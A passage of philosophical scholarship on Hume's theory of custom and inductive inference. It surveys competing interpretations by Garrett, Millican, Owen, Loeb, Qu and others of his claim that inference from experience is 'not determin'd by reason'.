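Hume has so far reached custom largely by elimination, but animals give him more direct evidence for it. An experienced hunting horse knows what height it can leap and does not attempt more. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to younger dogs and waits where the hare is likely to double back. Both animals use past experience to infer something they do not perceive. Hume thinks they obviously have no argument for the uniformity of nature. Any such argument would be too difficult for dogs and infants, and even philosophers have trouble finding one. Since animals learn from experience much as we do, he infers that the same thing enables both to do so.

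That is itself an inference from like effects to like causes, but Hume never proposed to stop making such inferences. A better objection is that the greyhound example shows only that a creature can infer without an argument, not that people always do. People, unlike dogs, design experiments. Hume has to say that when we do this we still rely on custom but direct it by reflection, as the owner of the houseplant does.

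### Sound inference and prejudice

Custom also produces beliefs that Hume thinks worthless. Liars who repeat their lies often enough come to remember them as true, and after a death in the household, servants can scarcely believe that the person is gone. Hume guesses that people owe more than half of their opinions to education, by which he means hearing the same things since infancy. He adds in *Of unphilosophical probability* that the kinds of probability philosophers reject come from the same principles as the kinds they accept. An inference is therefore not good merely because custom produced it.

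Prejudice is his main example. People form what he calls "general rules", such as that an Irishman cannot have wit, and hold to them even while a witty Irishman is talking. He gives the similar case of a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who trembles even though he knows the cage will hold him, because he has learned from experience to associate great heights with falling.

Chamberlain takes these general rules to be very fast, automatic beliefs and finds in Hume something like a theory of implicit bias. On this reading, the sight of the ground makes the man think of falling before he can consider the bars, and no conclusion he reaches will stop this from happening again. But he can look at the bars and remember other things that iron has supported. Each gives him an idea of being safe, and these ideas combine as the images of the nineteen ships did. Reflection changes what we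 attend to, and custom still produces the belief. Someone prejudiced against the Irish could similarly attend to what this Irishman is saying. They may still have the prejudiced thought without endorsing it.

The interpretation fits Hume's claim that all reasoning is an effect of custom. It also suggests that a careful inference differs from a prejudice because it draws on more of our relevant experience, although Hume never puts it that way.

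He does provide rules for being careful. Hume, in *Of the Understanding*, lists eight of them:

1. A cause and its effect must be contiguous in space and time.
2. The cause must come before the effect.
3. The two must be constantly conjoined.
4. The same cause always produces the same effect, and the same effect never has a different cause.
5. If different things have the same effect, they produce it through some quality they share.
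6. If similar things have different effects, the difference comes from some respect in which they are unlike.
7. If an effect grows or shrinks with its cause, each part of the cause contributes a part of the effect.
8. If something exists for a time without producing an effect, it cannot be the only cause of that effect.

John Stuart Mill later made similar rules famous as methods of experimental enquiry. The man in the cage can apply them by comparing people who fall from a great height with people at the same height who do not. The two groups differ in whether something is holding them up, and the cage is holding him up.

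Hume says that we learn the fourth rule from experience, so these rules owe their influence to custom too. He admits that a sceptic may enjoy watching us use one set of general rules to correct another. We still have some reason to prefer the careful set, because our hasty judgements have often turned out to be wrong when we looked again. That is a good reason for anyone who already trusts experience, but not for someone who doubts whether past results bear on future ones.

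### Two kinds of doubt

By the end of Book 1 of the *Treatise*, Hume worries that correcting ourselves may have no stopping point. I may check a judgement by considering how often I have been wrong, but that estimate is also a judgement and might be wrong too. Hume argues that each check adds a new doubt, and that together these doubts would reduce any belief to nothing. This is questionable, because a second check can also raise our confidence. Millican (2025), in *Hume's Sceptical Crisis, and His Second Thoughts*, notes that for Hume we keep our beliefs only through "carelessness and in-attention".

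Hume finds this disturbing. Our inability to take long, abstruse reasoning to heart saves us, but it seems a trivial fact about the imagination. If we trust every such quirk, we have no grounds to object to superstition, but if we trust none of them and follow careful reasoning alone, that reasoning destroys itself. Hume concludes that we must choose "betwixt a false reason and none at all".

Hume finds no argument that resolves his doubts. He dines, plays backgammon and talks with his friends, and a few hours later the doubts look so cold and strained that he cannot bring himself to return to them. He goes back to philosophy because he is curious and would feel he was missing a pleasure if he stayed away. He decides that reasoning deserves our assent when it is lively and joins with some inclination of ours. It is hard to tell whether he means this as a justification or as a description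 of how he recovered.

Hume is calmer in the first *Enquiry*. In *Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy*, he distinguishes antecedent scepticism, which is doubting our faculties before any enquiry, from consequent scepticism, which is doubting them because enquiry has revealed a fault. He attributes antecedent scepticism to Descartes, who wanted to prove that our faculties were trustworthy before relying on them. Hume thinks that nobody could really achieve such a doubt, and that nobody who did could escape it, since any proof would use the same faculties. Consequent scepticism might arise from noticing that an oar looks bent in water. This sort of doubt is often curable, because we can learn to allow for the effect of the water.

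Hume discusses induction under consequent scepticism, but a set of course notes, Pomona College's *History of Modern Philosophy Spring 2025* (2025), places his doubts about it nearer the antecedent kind, because he simply demands a justification and shows that we have none. This reading has some merit, since his negative argument shows that our inferences lack support, not that custom has led us into error. However, Hume reached his doubt by examining how we actually reason, so it does follow from enquiry, and he never asks us to stop inferring until we find a justification.

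Hume leaves the doubt unanswered. He says that custom, "like other instincts, may be fallacious and deceitful", and asks what good could come of dwelling on this. He thinks that if everyone lived by extreme doubt, all action would cease and people would die, though he sees little danger of this because human nature is too strong. This is a reason to put the doubt aside, but not evidence that custom is right. He keeps a milder scepticism, which calls for some modesty in all our judgements and limits what we enquire into. He argues that if we cannot say why we believe, after a thousand trials, that a stone will fall, we should not expect to settle how worlds began.

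### Does custom have a job to do?

In the *Enquiry*, Hume nevertheless says that whatever takes the place of argument must have "equal weight and authority". Cottrell (2024), in *Natural Teleology in Hume's "Sceptical Solution"*, finds four features of custom that might give it this authority: its usefulness, unavoidability, reliability and natural function. Scholars have defended each of them. Hsueh Qu, for example, emphasises evidence of reliability.

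Cottrell argues that custom's function explains when its inferences are warranted, and why it is useful and hard to resist. Just as the heart's function is to circulate blood, custom's is to supply us reliably with true beliefs about ordinary things we have not yet observed. An inference is warranted when it comes from custom performing this function well. Custom is useful because we need such beliefs to survive, and it is hard to resist so that bad reasoning cannot easily interfere with it. Cottrell relies on the end of Section 5, where Hume says that something so necessary to life could not safely be left to reason, which is slow, absent in infancy and prone to error. Hume says that nature has given us an instinct instead, just as it has taught us to move our limbs without teaching us about the muscles.

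The proposal also explains why Hume confines us to common life. Our survival has never depended on beliefs about the origin of the universe, so custom has no function there. An argument from the order in nature to a designer would therefore be unwarranted. But this limit may be too narrow for Hume, who counts astronomy and history among the proper subjects of enquiry. Hardly anyone needs true beliefs about distant planets or the reign of Nero to survive. Hume describes philosophy as the reflections of common life "methodized and corrected", which could cover astronomy. But then we need a criterion other than survival for where enquiry should stop.

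There is also some doubt about whether Hume believed in natural functions. In a 1739 letter, he told the philosopher Francis Hutcheson that appeals to final causes, meaning the purposes things serve, were "pretty uncertain & unphilosophical". Cottrell replies that Hume was objecting to talk about the purpose of a whole human being, and could still allow that hearts and mental faculties have functions. This reply is fair, but it shows only that Hume could have believed in natural functions.

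Kevin Meeker raises a different objection. We can conceive of a mind whose function is to expect heat the first time it encounters a flame, and Cottrell's account seems to make that expectation warranted without any experience. Hume's argument that we learn causes only from experience would then have a gap. Cottrell answers that Hume was asking about our minds, which do not work this way, as the example of the marble slabs shows.

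It seems that no one can show that custom is reliable without using induction, so the charge of circularity applies here too. Hume says that our thoughts have so far matched the course of nature, but only custom leads us to expect that they will continue to. Cottrell can accept this, because on his account a creature's inferences can be warranted even if it cannot show that they are. A greyhound's expectation about the hare may be warranted although the greyhound could never defend it, and our belief that custom is reliable may be warranted in the same way.

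This would give us warrant without a proof, but how much the warrant is worth depends on what counts as functioning well. Suppose nature changed overnight and bread became poisonous. At breakfast we would still expect it to nourish us, and custom would be operating just as it always had. If operating as usual is enough for warrant, we can be warranted even when custom is no longer reliable. If custom must also be reliable, our warrant depends on whether nature has changed, and before we eat we can judge that only by induction.

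## What Hume meant by "not determin'd by reason"

Hume concludes in the *Treatise* that when the mind passes from one object to a belief in another, "it is not determin'd by reason". He despised superstition and wanted to bring experimental reasoning into the study of human nature, yet this conclusion seems to imply that we have no better grounds for expecting bread to nourish us than for believing a fortune-teller. He also attributes inference from experience to reason in Book 3, where he says that reason influences what we do partly by discovering "the connexion of causes and effects". Scholars have tried to reconcile these views, and they disagree mainly about what he meant by "reason".

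### A very demanding notion of reason

Antony Flew (1961) and David Stove (1973) took Hume to assume that premises give a reason for a conclusion only if they guarantee it, as in a valid deduction. Inferences from experience never meet that standard, so on this reading Hume thinks we have no reason to make them. This reading fits his remark in the *Treatise* that even after observing a constant conjunction "we have no reason to draw any inference" about objects we have not experienced.

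If that were his standard, however, his argument could have been much shorter. We can always conceive that the next loaf will poison us, so no inference about it is deductively valid. Millican points out that Hume goes on to consider a probable argument for the uniformity principle and to show that it would be circular. Someone who accepted only deductive proof would have dismissed probable arguments at once. The reading also leaves Hume contradicting himself. Flew accepted this, calling Hume's inconsistency in weighing the evidence for miracles "flagrant and embarrassing".

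Barry Stroud reached an equally sceptical reading in 1977 without attributing this standard to Hume. In his summary, "all possible beliefs about the unobserved are tied for last place". He suggested that Hume relied on a regress. My experience of past loaves gives me a reason to expect nourishment only if I have a reason to count it as evidence, and then I need a reason for that too. Millican finds little sign of this argument in the text. Hume's reply about hidden powers in the *Treatise* comes close to a regress, but his main objection to probable arguments is that they are circular.

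In 1975 Tom Beauchamp and Thomas Mappes proposed that Hume adopts the deductive standard only to discredit it. On their reading, if reason by that standard cannot establish even that a struck billiard ball will move, philosophers who apply the standard have badly misdescribed human reason. When Hume later credits reason with finding causes, he means the broader faculty that people actually have. This reading removes the contradiction, and versions of it became popular in the 1980s.

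In *Reason, Induction and Causation in Hume's Philosophy*, a public debate held in Edinburgh, Garrett and Millican (2011) recall that they came to this reading independently and found much the same faults in it. The reading doesn't explain why Hume considers probable arguments at all. Hume also keeps his conclusion, which we would not expect if he had only been turning his opponents' assumption against them. At the end of the first *Enquiry* he still says, in his own voice, that we cannot give "a satisfactory reason" for believing that a stone will fall.

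The conclusion would also have surprised few people, because John Locke, the most influential British philosopher of the time, had already accepted that probable reasoning falls short of certainty. Hume thought his own conclusion would throw people "loose from all common systems", so he must have meant something stronger.

### A claim about causes

The American philosopher Don Garrett argued in 1997 that Hume uses "reason" in a single sense, for the faculty of making inferences, and that "determin'd" means caused. When I infer that this bread will nourish me, I am using reason. But custom, not a further piece of reasoning, causes me to go from past loaves to this one. Garrett compares custom to a subcontractor because it carries out a step that reasoning from experience requires but cannot supply.

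On this reading Hume does not contradict himself, because an inference can belong to reason even though reasoning did not produce it. The wording of the *Treatise* supports Garrett. Hume rules out demonstrative and probable reasoning and immediately concludes that reason does not produce the inference, as if reason consisted of nothing else. He also titles a section on animals' inferences *Of the reason of animals*.

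On Garrett's reading, Hume is therefore making a psychological claim, and does not say whether we ought to trust our inferences. The claim still bears on that question, because if reasoning can lead people to believe in uniformity only if they already presuppose it, then the belief cannot get its merit from reasoning that is independent of it.

Garrett at first stated the conclusion more narrowly, as the claim that we do not come to adopt induction by recognising an argument for its reliability. Millican objected that this is a claim about our general practice, whereas Hume says there is an unsupported step in "all reasonings from experience". In 1998 Garrett revised the claim to cover every such inference. He now took Hume to mean that reasoning cannot cause us to move from what we have observed to what we predict.

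People who learn from a single experiment pose a problem for the revised claim. The houseplant owner who blames an unfamiliar insect for the holes in a leaf already believes that like causes have like effects and uses this belief as a premise, so the owner seems to cross the gap by reasoning. Garrett answered that the later inference includes the earlier reasoning behind the premise, and that this earlier reasoning contains a step no argument supports.

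Millican thinks this confuses arguing for a principle with using it. The owner may have accepted the principle in childhood and no longer need to go through the grounds for it. If we are asking what happens in the owner's mind now, the old reasoning is not part of the answer. Garrett's answer works better if we are asking what the inference ultimately rests on, but that is close to asking what justifies it.

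David Owen, in 1999, also read the argument as psychology. He took "reason" to mean what he thought Locke meant by it, a faculty that works through chains of intermediate ideas. On this reading, Hume's point is that we do not make probable inferences this way. We see a flame and expect heat, with no idea in between. Owen thinks Hume was rejecting this account of reason, whereas Garrett thinks he was using a notion of his own.

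Owen relies heavily on the sentence in the *Treatise* that begins "If reason determin'd us". He takes it to say that if there were an intermediate step, it would be the uniformity principle, but Hume soon drops this condition. Owen's reading also leaves a gap in the argument. People often reason from beliefs they have no good grounds for, so the principle could be an intermediate step even if nothing supported it.

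### A claim about support

In 1995 Millican read Hume as attacking a traditional view of reason as a kind of perception. Locke held that the mind perceives a certain connexion between ideas in a demonstration, and a probable one in probable reasoning. On Millican's reading, Hume denied that we perceive any connexion, even a probable one, between past loaves of bread and the next. Such a denial would have seriously challenged his readers' beliefs. But this interpretation requires Hume to use "reason" in a sense he meant to reject, and Garrett objected that the text gives no sign that he did. Millican came to agree with Garrett after studying how Hume and his contemporaries wrote about mental faculties.

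He now holds that Hume uses "reason" to mean our whole faculty of discerning truth, which judges what we perceive and remember as well as what we infer. On this reading, Hume concludes that nothing available to this faculty supports the step from observed to unobserved. This conclusion still refutes Locke's account of probable reasoning, though "reason" no longer takes its meaning from that account.

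Millican resolves the original puzzle by distinguishing a process from the steps within it. Inferring from experience is an operation of reason, but one step in it is mechanical and involves no insight. In Millican's analogy, we say that a climber is "supported only by a rope", even when the rope is tied to a mountain, because the rope is the weakest part of the support. Similarly, Hume says that the whole inference is not founded on reason, even though other parts of it may involve careful measurement or calculation.

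Millican argues that, for Hume, a process can belong to reason even if one of its steps is unsupported. If every rational process needed a rational foundation, that foundation would need one too, until we reached something that reason simply perceived to be true. Hume thought that induction had no such foundation, so on that requirement he would have had to stop treating it as part of reason, and he plainly didn't. This reading makes Hume's position consistent, but it doesn't show that he was entitled to it, since the negative argument gives no reason to think that a process with an unsupported step can be rational.

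### The debate between Garrett and Millican

Much of Garrett and Millican's debate is about how broad a faculty Hume means by "reason". In the *Treatise*, Hume asks whether experience works on us through the understanding or the imagination, and in the same sentence he rephrases the question as whether "reason" determines us. Millican thinks Hume changes the word only for variety. While the *Treatise* was in press, Hume moved a footnote from Book 2 to Book 1 and changed its contrast between the imagination and "the understanding" to one between the imagination and "reason". Writers of the time commonly used "the understanding" for our whole capacity to know things, so Millican concludes that "reason" was just as broad. Hume also calls reason "the discovery of truth or falshood".

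Locke had used "understanding" broadly and "reason" narrowly. Garrett agrees with Millican that Hume uses the two words roughly interchangeably, but Millican thinks that Hume widened "reason" to match "understanding", while Garrett thinks that he narrowed "understanding" until it meant little more than reasoning and intuition. The footnote fits Garrett's reading at least as well, because both versions of it identify the faculty with "our demonstrative and probable reasonings". Garrett adds that memory also gives us truths, yet Hume never includes it in the understanding. And in the section where Hume calls reason the discovery of truth, he rules out only demonstrative and probable reasoning before concluding that moral distinctions do not come from reason. Garrett seems to have the better case in the *Treatise*, and Millican concedes that its argument about induction favours Garrett's reading.

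The first *Enquiry* is more favourable to Millican, because Hume also rules out the senses and intuition there. Neither is a kind of inference, so excluding them would be pointless if "reason" meant only the faculty of inference. Garrett replies that Hume mentions the senses only to describe the information we have before we infer anything, and that Hume's closing statement mentions only argument. But Hume goes through the senses and intuition twice in Section 4, which looks deliberate. And "argument" did not have to mean a chain of steps. Samuel Johnson's dictionary, from the same period, defines it as "a reason alleged for or against any thing".

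Garrett can allow for intuition, since he counts it as part of the understanding, and Hume denies that our inferences rest on "any process of the understanding". So even if the *Enquiry* has a wider faculty in view, Hume's conclusion might still be about causes. That depends partly on what Hume means by "founded" and "supported". Millican takes these words to be about justification. Garrett points out that, for Hume, superstition is founded on fear, and fear causes superstition but doesn't justify it.

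Hume's later choice of words supports Millican here. Millican finds that Hume repeatedly calls custom or the imagination a foundation of our inferences in the *Treatise*, but never in the *Abstract* or the *Enquiry*. Those two works describe custom's influence in 19 passages, always in terms we can read as causal. If a foundation were just a cause, Hume would have had little reason to stop calling custom a foundation, so he seems to have come to distinguish foundations from causes.

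Millican's main objection to the causal reading is that bad arguments also cause beliefs. He imagines someone who reasons that God has made us expect the future to resemble the past, that God is no deceiver, and that the future will therefore resemble the past. Hume would reply that without induction we could not prove that God exists. That is a good objection to the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument persuades nobody. To prove that no reasoning causes us to trust the past, Hume would have to rule out bad reasoning as well, and he never tries to.

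Garrett has a good answer for bad probable arguments, which presuppose uniformity just as good ones do. Bad demonstrations are harder for him. He says that they are not really demonstrations and that the faulty part comes from the imagination. Millican replies that a logic student who produces an invalid deduction has still produced an argument, so a faculty of producing arguments must be responsible for it.

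Garrett's answer has two drawbacks. If reason produces only sound demonstrations, then his faculty of inference has a standard of success built into it and begins to look like Millican's faculty for discerning truth. The answer would also leave open the possibility that a faulty demonstration, rather than custom, leads us to infer the future from the past.

### Infants, animals and Loeb's answer

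Hume ends Section 4 of the *Enquiry* (paragraph 4.23) by observing that peasants, infants and even animals learn from experience. If someone says that an argument leads a child to avoid a candle flame, he asks them to produce that argument. They cannot reply that the argument is too difficult to find, because then it could not be what moves the child. He concludes that "it is not reasoning which engages us" to expect the future to be like the past, and says that this is what he meant to prove in the section.

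This is probably the best evidence for a causal reading. If Hume had only wanted to know what justifies induction, a difficult argument that no child could follow would have been a good answer, but he doesn't accept it as one. Millican regards the passage as a closing point in support of a conclusion Hume has already reached. He also notes that someone could think induction has a rational basis without thinking that animals grasp it. This is a reasonable comment on how little the passage adds to the argument, but it doesn't explain why Hume describes the purpose of the whole section as he does.

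Louis Loeb suggested in 2006 that Hume ignores bad arguments because he takes it for granted that inferences from experience are justified. If a bad argument caused these inferences, they would not be justified, so Hume can leave bad arguments out when he looks for the cause. Since there is no good argument either, the cause must be something else. For Loeb, custom can justify a belief even if the believer knows nothing about how custom works, so children and animals can have justified beliefs too.

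This explains an otherwise puzzling silence. Hume does say that the conclusion about bread "may justly be inferred", but he introduces the remark with "I shall allow, if you please", which sounds like a concession for the sake of argument. Millican finds no text in which Hume requires the cause to be compatible with justification, and thinks the requirement fits poorly with the argument's sceptical tone. He adds that philosophers of the period generally expected people to have access to whatever justified their beliefs.

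Loeb also argued that, for Hume, reasoning can justify a person's belief only if the person has actually gone through it, not if they merely could have done so with more reflection. Qu, in *Hume's Positive Argument on Induction*, uses this to reconcile the passage about infants with a reading on which Hume's conclusion is about justification. A child has gone through no argument for uniformity, so no argument justifies the child's belief. Qu admits that this does not fully account for Hume's statement of what he set out to prove.

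### Must the two arguments answer the same question?

Owen argued that a psychological account of custom would be a hopeless answer to a doubt about justification. Since Hume offers custom as the solution to his doubts, Owen inferred that the doubts were psychological. Qu agrees that Hume's negative and positive arguments must address the same question, but thinks both are about justification.

Qu rejects the suggestion that Hume looked for both a cause and a justification, found that reason provided neither, and then settled for a cause. Hume says that whatever replaces argument must have "equal weight and authority". If custom caused our inferences without justifying them, it would do only half of what we had expected reason to do.

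But "authority" can also mean mere influence. Qu finds "weight and authority" in three other places in Hume, and thinks it concerns what we ought to give weight to in two of them and psychological influence in the third. The context is more helpful, because Hume is reassuring readers who fear that his philosophy might "undermine the reasonings of common life". A discovery about where our beliefs come from would hardly frighten anyone unless it also seemed to show that they were unjustified.

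Qu has better evidence a few paragraphs later, where Hume says that a chain of inferences about matters of fact has to end in something we perceive or remember, or else the belief is "entirely without foundation". He cannot mean that the belief would have no cause, because he thought everything has one. If "foundation" means justification here, it probably means the same in Section 4, where he asks for the foundation of all conclusions from experience.

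This is a good reason to think the negative argument is about justification, but the positive argument could still be about causes. Millican also takes "foundation" to mean more than a cause, and holds that custom causes our inferences without being their foundation. On his reading, Hume looks for a foundation and finds none. Qu can better explain why Hume calls his account of custom a "solution" and gives custom equal authority. Millican can better explain why the *Enquiry* never calls custom a foundation.

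### Where Garrett and Millican agree

Qu notes that the two sides accept most of the same claims. Both think Hume showed that reasoning does not cause the step from past to future, and that this matters for justification. They disagree about which of these he meant to conclude.

Garrett and Millican also agree that custom leads us to infer the future from the past, and that we presuppose nature is uniform by acting as though it were, usually without thinking about it. Both reject the idea that Hume pictured reason as a spectator inside the mind. They think that his argument is good and that he nonetheless approved of induction.

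Garrett and Millican also agree that, for Hume, we are entitled to rely on our faculties from the start, until we find something wrong with them. Garrett thinks memory, the senses and reasoning each have this authority in their own right, whereas he takes Millican to hold that they have it only as parts of the understanding. On either reading, Hume does not require us to prove that induction is reliable before we use it.
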